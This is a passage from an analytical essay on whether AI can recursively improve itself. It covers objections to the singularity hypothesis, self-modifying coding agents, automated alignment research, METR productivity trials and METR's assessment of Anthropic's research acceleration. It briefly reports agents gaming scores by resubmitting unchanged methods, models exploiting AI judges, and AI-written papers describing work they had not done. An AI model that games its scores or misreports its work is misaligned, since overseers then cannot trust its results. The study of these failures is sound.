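Chalmers also gives a version of the argument for people who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. It requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as curing diseases. The link is an extra assumption, and it is the one that fails in the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Chalmers replies that better programmers need not be better doctors, as long as they can build better doctors. That helps only if building a good doctor is mostly a programming problem, but building one may also take years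 of patient records.

### Thorstad's objections

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with one example. He suggests that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives two good reasons not to rely on this example. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so his success shows nothing about the fortieth generation of self-improving machines. Many of his contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, which suggests that intelligence and design ability are different.

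Thorstad mainly disputes the idea that very fast growth could continue for a long time. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares such models to a famous one from 1960, which extrapolated world population growth and reached an infinite number of people by 2026.

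Thorstad expects self-improvement to slow down because good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research. Thorstad argues that artificial researchers would face the same decline, because its cause is the problem rather than the people working on it.

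He is right about the cause, but the chip example can also support the other side. If the capacity of chips doubled every two years, it grew about three-million-fold over those 43 years. If programs running on the chips had done the research, and their number had grown with the chips' capacity, the research workforce would have grown three-million-fold while each worker became 18 times less productive. Real chip research also needs factories and experiments, so this is far from a forecast. But falling productivity alone doesn't settle how far self-improvement could go when the research produces more researchers.

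Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and other tasks. This objection depends on the choice of scale, as the odds of winning at chess showed. He reasonably replies that anyone who prefers a scale with exponential gains must explain why intelligence measured that way would give a machine the powers people attribute to superintelligence.

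His remaining argument is that a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, respond by distinguishing a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which they consider much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that a rapid change large enough to matter for safety is credible.

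Thorstad's objections seem strong against the claim that a machine could become thousands of times more intelligent than a person. They seem much weaker against premise 3, that AI passes the best humans, or against a burst of progress that fits ten years of research into one. His own example of a bottleneck, a case of Amdahl's law, still allows an almost tenfold speed-up.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

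In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a brain is only one part of what makes a person intelligent. A child who grew up without human contact would not become a scientist, and a scientist relies on language, books, instruments and colleagues. On this view, civilisation as a whole designs new technology, so a single machine with a better "brain" would be held back by its surroundings. Chollet added that science already improves its own tools, yet it advances at a roughly steady pace while using ever more people and money.

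In a reply published the same year, Yudkowsky agreed that surroundings matter but argued that brains differ greatly in what they can get out of the same surroundings. A chimpanzee raised by a human family doesn't learn physics. He also objected to the comparison with science, because scientists have improved their instruments and institutions but not their brains. The history of science therefore can't show what happens when the brain improves too.

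They also disagreed about whether general intelligence is possible. Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method beats any other on average over all possible problems. If every sequence of coin tosses is equally likely, for example, nobody can predict the next toss better than anybody else. Yudkowsky answered that the real world has regularities, and that a method that finds them quickly will do better almost everywhere. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses as a guide a standard theoretical measure of machine intelligence that reflects this answer. The measure averages a system's performance over every task a computer could simulate but gives more weight to simpler tasks.

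Yudkowsky's argument about general intelligence is more convincing than Chollet's. Chollet's point about civilisation holds up better, but it now bears less on whether AI can improve itself, because language models train on much of what civilisation has written down and work inside companies that supply tools, chips and colleagues. His argument mainly raises the standard for superintelligence, since a machine would have to replace a whole research community to advance science without people.

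### Waiting for experiments

Many physical theories can fit everything known so far, and further thought alone cannot show which one is true. Physicists have to run experiments, which take time. Thinking faster doesn't make cells divide sooner or shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. Genewein and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, accept that even digital researchers working at superhuman speed would have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results.

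But a better researcher needs fewer experiments. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 chemicals kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a week. Testing them one after another could take 19 years. If the chemicals can be mixed safely, a researcher can test half of the remaining candidates together each week and find the right one in ten weeks. She can even find it in one week by giving each chemical a different ten-digit binary number and testing ten mixtures at once. The first mixture contains every chemical whose first digit is 1, the second contains every chemical whose second digit is 1, and so on. The mixtures that kill the bacterium show which digits of the chemical's number are 1.

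So intelligence can eliminate all but the last week of waiting in this example. But it can't reduce the number of tests below ten, because nine yes-or-no results can tell apart only 512 chemicals.

Simulation can replace some experiments. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein in far less time than a laboratory needs to determine it, but it learned from shapes that laboratories had spent decades collecting. A simulation's accuracy is limited by the laws or data that go into it, so simulation is most useful in fields where people have already done many experiments.

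This objection is weaker for AI research than for medicine, because most AI experiments run on computers. Researchers still have to wait for chips, which is the problem of experimental compute that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. The objection applies almost fully to building new chip factories and power stations.

### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who trains language models, accepts that self-improvement has begun but doubts it will take off. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026, he argues that in a runaway loop, improvements would have to drive further improvements, produce bigger gains each time and continue without losing efficiency. He expects friction to prevent all three.

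Self-improvement meets friction partly because AI agents do best at improving a single number, such as a model's loss on a test, while good researchers have to make many ideas work together without damaging anything else. Lambert estimates that more than 90 per cent of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. He also remembers the excitement about "AutoML", software that was supposed to find the best model designs automatically, when he was a doctoral student, but it never changed his job.

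Lambert also argues that each additional agent adds less than the one before. A researcher who directs three or four agents gets much more done. Some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but few could think of 300 useful tasks every day. Lambert expects AI managers to soon have the same problem, partly because similar models tend to propose similar solutions. People in the company will also still decide who gets the most expensive computers, though he considers this a minor obstacle.

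These descriptions of research are realistic, but friction alone doesn't stop a feedback loop. A nuclear chain reaction also has losses. Each uranium atom that splits releases two or three neutrons, and the reaction continues as long as an average of at least one splits another atom, even if more than half are wasted. Lambert would need to show that the losses push the feedback below the level at which it sustains itself. The rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues supports him for now, though not by a safe margin.

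His forecast that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight is also difficult to check, because the shape depends on the measure. When he wrote, progress already looked linear on the Epoch Capabilities Index but exponential on METR's time horizons.

### Whether language models are the wrong path

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and long led AI research at Meta, doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence. He thinks a machine needs a model of how the physical world behaves, and that it could learn this much better from video or from acting in the world than from text.

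He has also argued that a system which writes one token at a time is bound to go wrong, because small risks of error accumulate over its tokens, as they do over the steps of a long proof. If each token has a one in a thousand chance of error, only about one answer in 22,000 would reach 10,000 tokens without one. The calculation is correct if errors can't be repaired. But reasoning models often notice a mistake and start again, and their success on tasks that take people many hours is strong evidence that they can recover from errors.

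LeCun's point about the physical world is harder to dismiss. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the current approach, which leaves a model's parameters fixed after training, is not enough for human-level AI. Researchers are looking for ways to let models keep learning while in use and remember what they learn.

Even if LeCun is right, language models might still help bring about superintelligence by speeding up the search for another kind of model that can reach it. Suppose it takes a team six months to build and test a new kind of model, and AI agents cut that to two weeks. The team can then try 13 ideas in the time it used to need for one. The speedup would help even if people still came up with all the ideas.

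Lambert is sceptical of this step as well. He expects AI to make the industry much better at improving its current methods, but worries that this won't produce the new paradigms it needs. Genewein and colleagues describe a possible reason, which they call the abstraction barrier. Models learn mainly from concepts that humans have already formed, so they may be poor at forming new ones from raw observations. If the barrier is real, automated researchers would test other people's ideas faster but rarely have revolutionary ideas of their own. Faster testing would still shorten the search for new paradigms, unless too few ideas are worth testing.

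### Four routes to superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* sets an unusually high bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI). It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as capable as a median human at most cognitive tasks, while an ASI must outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything. In the paper's example, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than they would in perhaps a tenth of the time.

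Genewein and colleagues describe four routes between the two, which could all be open at once. Developers could keep scaling up models, data and computing power, or discover a fundamentally different way to build AI. Large numbers of AGI systems could work together as a company or a market does. AI could also improve AI recursively, whether by rewriting code, by producing proofs, tools and data from which later models learn, or by dividing work more efficiently and using the resources saved to run more agents.

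They list possible obstacles, including shortages of data, money and energy, research that gets harder, and a deliberate slowdown by governments. They also raise an evaluation problem. Improving a system beyond human level requires a judge that can tell which of two superhuman answers is better. When no program can check the answers, people may be unable to judge them, and a model can learn to exploit an AI judge.

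For each obstacle, the paper also names something that could overcome it, and it leaves the outcome open. Its framework is therefore more useful as a list of things to measure than as an argument for either side.

### Ways to exceed the best humans

The simplest way for a machine to outdo a person without having better ideas is to think faster. A system that thinks like a good engineer but ten times as fast does ten years of thinking in one. This requires faster chips or more efficient software, but no deeper understanding of intelligence. However, speed can't supply a missing ability. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

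Copying a good AI researcher takes even less insight. A laboratory that has one can run as many copies as its chips allow, and the cost of running each copy falls over time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of at least four each year. If it kept falling fourfold a year, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

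How much the copies could achieve is disputed. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity*, one of its authors imagined duplicating Ava, a talented engineer. He argued that a company hiring a thousand more people has to accept weaker and weaker candidates, whereas every copy of Ava is as good as the first, and the copies can go on to learn different things. A critic answered that a company made up of Avas would share all her blind spots. Suppose each researcher has an even chance of overlooking a certain flaw. Ten independent researchers would all miss it about once in a thousand times, but ten identical ones would miss it half the time. Copies are therefore more useful for work that divides into many separate tasks than for criticising one another.

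Machines are already ahead of people in one aspect of memory. A language model can take in several books in seconds, and its knowledge covers more fields than any one expert's. Scaling was enough to achieve this, but getting a model to remember last month's failed experiments and learn from them, as an employee does, is harder. Developers can store notes for a model to look up, but teaching it continually without damaging what it already knows probably requires new ideas.

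Coordination is the least certain of these advantages. People share what they know slowly, through speech and writing, which is one reason large organisations need so many layers of managers. An AI system can pass its entire memory to a copy, and an AI chief executive could in principle talk to every employee. But copying agents is easier than organising a million of them to achieve more than a thousand would. Genewein and colleagues observe that groups of AI agents today gain mostly from working in parallel and hardly at all from real specialisation.

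Speed, copies and breadth of knowledge could thus let AI surpass any individual's output without a new theory of intelligence, if somebody first builds a system worth copying. It is less clear whether these advantages would meet the standard of *From AGI to ASI*. Unlike a million average people with no expert training, a million average AI systems might beat ten thousand physicists at physics, if one system could learn physics to an expert's level and share what it learned with the rest.

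How far AI could surpass humans in the quality of its ideas depends on the task. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence with humans. Chess supports his view, since programs now play far better than any human champion. In noughts and crosses there is no room for improvement, because a child who knows the game can always force a draw. Choosing experiments probably lies in between. Cutting the number of tests needed to find the chemical from 999 to ten is an enormous improvement, but no successor, however intelligent, can find it reliably with nine.

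## Controlled tests of AI systems doing AI research

Premise 4 is that AI research is among the tasks AI will master. Researchers can test this on today's systems by giving them research tasks and grading the results. The systems do very well when a program can score each attempt within minutes, and much worse when experts judge the finished work.

### Making training code faster

Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

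Anthropic calls this superhuman, and on this task it is, at least compared with a day's work by one person. But the gap is smaller when measured in doublings of speed, since code that runs 4 times faster has doubled in speed twice, and code that runs 52 times faster has doubled 5.7 times. The result also depends on how much waste the original code contains, and Anthropic warns against reading it as the speed-up to expect in real training. In the public speed contests that METR examined, where earlier competitors had already removed much of the waste, AI's contributions were modest.

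Google DeepMind measured how much its system AlphaEvolve sped up the training of real models. AlphaEvolve has language models propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds further proposals on the best ones. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov and colleagues reported that it had made one important operation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. By Amdahl's law, the time saved by speeding up one part of a process is limited by that part's share of the total, so the operation must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so AI had sped up the training of its own successors. But at 1 per cent a time, it would take about 70 such discoveries to halve the training time.

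### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent consists of a language model and the software around it, which supplies tools, stores notes and controls retries. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang and colleagues let agents edit that software. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Nobody knows how to prove this for a real coding agent, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, has that agent write a modified version of its own code, scores the new version on programming problems and adds it to the archive. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages.

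*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that the agents used frozen pretrained models, so all the gains came from the software around them. Newer models have since reached the top of SWE-bench, which suggests that improving the model raises performance more than improving the software around an old one.

The gains built up from round to round, but this doesn't show that the agents got better at improving themselves. A dog breeder can improve a breed for 80 generations without becoming a better breeder. Later systems address this more directly. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent based on its whole line of descendants, because an agent that solves many problems may still be poor at producing better agents. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares how several agents attempted the same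 task to find traits worth passing on.

*Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents edit the procedure by which they produce new versions. In principle, such a system could speed up its own improvement on any task that a computer can do. In the main experiments, however, people had written the rule for choosing which agents to modify, and the agents could not change it. A direct test of acceleration would have an early agent and a late agent each try to improve the same third agent, then compare the results.

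### Research with a score to beat

Repeating somebody else's research is a step closer to original work. In the CORE-Bench test, a model has to reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the test fifteen months later.

In April 2026, Anthropic described a project in which Claude agents designed every experiment on how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Results were scored on a scale from 0 per cent, the weak model's performance alone, to 100 per cent, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. The agents reached 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring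 rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a larger study of this kind, mostly on models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five safety tests, and the agent tried again. The agents never saw the test questions. A method was disqualified if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

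The agents made progress on all ten. For each behaviour, their top methods also beat the untrained model on a further test that the agents had not known about, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, after an average of 6.4 hours.

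The humans had a large disadvantage because they could not see a score and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If all methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best of 150 would still score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, while the best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per behaviour, would score only about 1 above. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct contest. The agents are also much cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers.

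Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well. Agents that get a score every half hour may have little need for an experienced researcher's taste in choosing a direction. However, all of them had read a survey of earlier human work and stayed close to it. On flattery, 98 per cent of their methods were versions of one approach that builds on a published technique.

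Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 helped to train a more capable model, an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, this changed the model's parameters. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set, of only 2,400 examples, brought the unfinished model to 65 per cent on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8 scores 72 per cent after Anthropic's full programme of alignment training. The result is impressive for so little data, although Sonnet 5 had been working to raise that score. The audit measured how well the model behaved, so the experiment did not test whether AI can make its successor more intelligent.

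### Research without a score

Some developers have tested AI systems on open-ended research by submitting AI-written papers to conferences. In 2025, three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 went through blind review for a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But peer review is a noisy test. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes.

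In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) designed a stricter test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, and one of the paper's authors graded what the agent wrote. The agent could not look up the answer, and the grader had spent months on the question. They did this with two papers, one on the personas that language models take on and how to control them, and the other on how to detect when the data in a table have changed so much that a model can no longer be trusted with them.

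The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that Chen and colleagues used. Each had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, separate chips for experiments and full web access. On a scale from 1 to 6, the graders gave the persona paper a 2 ("reject") and the other paper a 1 ("strong reject").

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' own, but the agents abandoned them after small tests with artificial or hand-picked data. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and spent much of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

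Both agents asked AI reviewers for comments many times. The reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. A researcher with days left might have started again, but the agents added caveats and made smaller claims. As a result, the persona agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting", according to its grader, David Africa. The agents stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

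When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, most of the same faults appeared. This agent had the opposite problem with its budget, using it up in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly.

The study is small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The original authors had used far more time and computing power, and the agents had to hand in a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the faults were serious enough that a more sympathetic grader would probably have rejected the papers too. Before the experiment, the median estimate among twelve of their collaborators was a 30 per cent chance of at least a "weak accept".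 Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, which was too pessimistic.

### Why one model passed and failed

Opus 4.8 did the work in both studies, so the different results must come mainly from the tasks. Chen and colleagues' agents received a numerical score after every attempt, so even an agent with poor judgement could keep what worked and drop the rest. In the shadow evaluations, a reviewer's "reject" indicated that a paper was bad but not which of many possible changes would make it good.

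Before Chen and colleagues' agents started, people had also made some of the hardest decisions by picking ten problems that already had good tests and checking that the tests measured what they should. In the shadow evaluations, the agent had to decide what evidence would settle the question, and it failed at this. Chen and colleagues also compared their agents' work with ideas that people had developed in a day and could not revise, while Kirgis and colleagues compared theirs with months of work.

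A smaller experiment shows how much self-improvement depends on scoring each change. Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 the records of failed pilot runs and asked it to improve the software around the agents. The model made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none of them seemed to fix the main problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine can make equally bad changes, but its tests expose them.

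Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers could provide the missing score, since they consistently rejected the bad papers. Laboratories could then use the reviewers' verdicts in reinforcement learning. However, both papers were bad, so the reviewers may simply reject everything. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a worse possibility for research that is hard to check, in which the results contain serious errors but convince both people and AI systems.

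Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. According to the news site Inc. Russia, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions set by the specialists who posed the problems, and 114 failed a check for scientific honesty, usually because they described work the systems had not done. Astra did best, passing that check with 11 of its 15 papers. But Astra also graded the papers, and human scientists agreed with its assessments of scientific quality only about two thirds of the time. Because the problems came from the physical sciences, the results are indirect evidence about how well these systems do AI research.

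Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the progress at leading laboratories depends on open-ended research. If most of it comes from improving results on known measures, as Anthropic believes, today's agents can already do a large part of the work. If it depends on noticing that a project has gone wrong and starting over, the agents still need people.

### Developers who felt faster

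AI can also speed up research by helping people who stay in charge. METR tested this between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the programmers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, but they took 19 per cent longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them 20 per cent faster.

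The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about programmers today. The programmers' mistaken belief that AI had sped them up is of more lasting interest. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it but felt like about 80, so they underestimated their time by a third even though they had just done the work themselves. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Davison that the trial does not fully explain why.

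If people at an AI laboratory make an error of the same size, a reported fourfold gain in output is really about 2.7-fold. That would still be large, but the error may differ with other people and better tools. Self-reports are therefore weak evidence for small gains and only rough evidence for large ones. Anthropic cites METR's research as a reason to think that its staff's true gain was somewhat lower than they estimated.

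METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more programmers and newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trust its results. They estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18 per cent for programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, but the margin of error ran from a 38 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase. For new recruits, the estimated cut was 4 per cent, which could also be due to chance.

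The main problem was that many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Others withheld tasks that they expected AI to speed up. If AI halves the time for half of a programmer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, and she withholds the first half, METR will find no effect. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have changed who took part. When somebody has several AI agents working on different tasks at once, the time spent on each task is hard to define.

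METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models do speed programmers up, probably by more than the data show. This is plausible, given how much the models have improved. But programmers' refusal to work without AI shows only that they expect it to help, as the programmers in the first trial also did.

METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, was designed to avoid these problems. Every participant used AI, so nobody had a reason to refuse, and everyone worked on the same task, so nobody could hold tasks back. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a model-training script. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

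This figure compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. It also comes from the kind of task AI does best. Still, results like this could eventually replace staff surveys in estimates of the feedback from AI to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15 per cent per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index compounds to 1.8 times after about four points. If Fable 5 is more than about four points ahead of Opus 4.6, the gain per point was below the threshold even on a task that suits AI well.

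## Records and staff reports from inside the laboratories

To tell whether a whole company is improving its models faster than before, researchers have to compare its models over several years, including unreleased ones, and check what else changed in that time, which an eight-hour experiment can't do. METR did both at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

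### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews with key employees, though these excluded some especially sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive.

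METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on the missing material. Much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and METR's team disagreed about it, although most came to believe in the doubling.

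Readers therefore get METR's opinion but see few of the measurements behind it. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. The main evidence outsiders can examine for themselves is a graph of test scores.

### Two slopes on one graph

The graph plots Anthropic's models by date and by their score on AECI, the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the explanatory page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few tests link AECI to the public index, so scores on the two aren't directly comparable.

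To look for acceleration, an analyst fits one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it. The estimate is the ratio of the two slopes:

acceleration = points per year after the break / points per year before it

METR put the break in October 2025 and estimated that the later slope was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A critic who replotted the graph on the forum LessWrong estimated the later slope at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15 (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). On these estimates, Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in one, measured at the earlier rate.

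The interval allows for chance but not for the analyst's choices, such as which models to include. The table compares METR's estimates with those in two system cards, the documents Anthropic publishes with new models.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 times |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, Anthropic's models including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
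| METR, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

The figure for Opus comes from Zvi Mowshowitz and the one for Haiku from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's 1.9 is higher than the Haiku card's 1.7 because METR included newer internal models. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. The 1.9 therefore updates the same measurement with more data and is not a second confirmation of it.

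The figure of 1.4 for all developers is harder to dismiss. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first explanation would weaken the headline result. For example, if the true earlier slope was 20 points a year instead of 15, a later slope of 29 would be only 1.45 times as fast. METR lists an unusually slow start between 2023 and 2025 as a reason it might have overestimated the acceleration.

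Claude Mythos belongs to a family of larger models than Opus, and a company that starts building larger models may get a single jump in its scores and then continue at the old pace. Dprkay found that public and internal scores together fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, which is still an acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's. Mowshowitz argues that a jump with no lasting change of pace was a defensible reading of the public models alone, but that the unreleased models make it hard to maintain.

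Outsiders also can't test the unreleased models. If Anthropic had released Model 4, Epoch AI could have scored it on public benchmarks and checked whether it is as far above the old trend there as it is on AECI.

### What sped up the research

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training runs grew throughout the period, but compute would steepen the slope only if it grew at a faster rate. A rough calculation supports METR. On the public index, ten times the training compute corresponds to about 15 points. If the same holds for AECI, adding another 14 points a year would have required compute to grow about 28-fold a year instead of, say, 3.3-fold.

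This rules out larger training runs but not all effects of having more chips. A laboratory can also use chips to run more experiments, which could lead to better algorithms even if AI gave the researchers no help. Some of the sceptics had pointed to the rapid growth in Anthropic's spending on compute.

Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could also have started the acceleration. In Rodriguez's podcast episode about the assessment, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the presenter says these causes can't explain why the acceleration has lasted so long. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but this is very uncertain.

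The 80 per cent refers to the increase in pace, not to the share of research that AI does. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the number. Outsiders can see that progress got faster on one index, but they largely have to rely on METR's judgement about the cause.

In interviews, employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by contributing fully autonomously, although METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, broadly agreed. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly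 how much". He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

### A faster pace and a self-sustaining one

None of this amounts to full automation. A company could double its pace by giving all its researchers much better tools while people still chose every experiment, and Anthropic's employees describe something close to that. McCandlish also read METR's findings as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

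A doubling doesn't prove self-sustaining acceleration either. The method fits two straight lines, so it can detect one change of pace but not whether the pace keeps rising. If Anthropic gained another 29 points next year, it would still be moving twice as fast as in 2025, but it would no longer be accelerating. Self-sustaining acceleration would also have to continue without extra staff or chips, and Anthropic was adding plenty of chips during the period METR studied. METR's figure also can't be compared directly with the threshold of 15 per cent per index point, which concerns how much each gain in capability adds to research effort.

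The assessment does contain some evidence of further acceleration. METR lists recent increases in some growth rates as a reason its estimate might be too low. It also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute and data, and found nothing that seemed likely to prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident that it found them all. Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version, so outside readers can't check it for bottlenecks that METR missed.

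METR's result is still stronger evidence than any of the published experiments for premise 5, that each gain in AI brings the next one sooner, because it covers a whole frontier company over a year instead of one script or one paper. But the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so the result is compatible with the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which AI improves rapidly at such tasks and more slowly at everything else.

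### A threshold at exactly two

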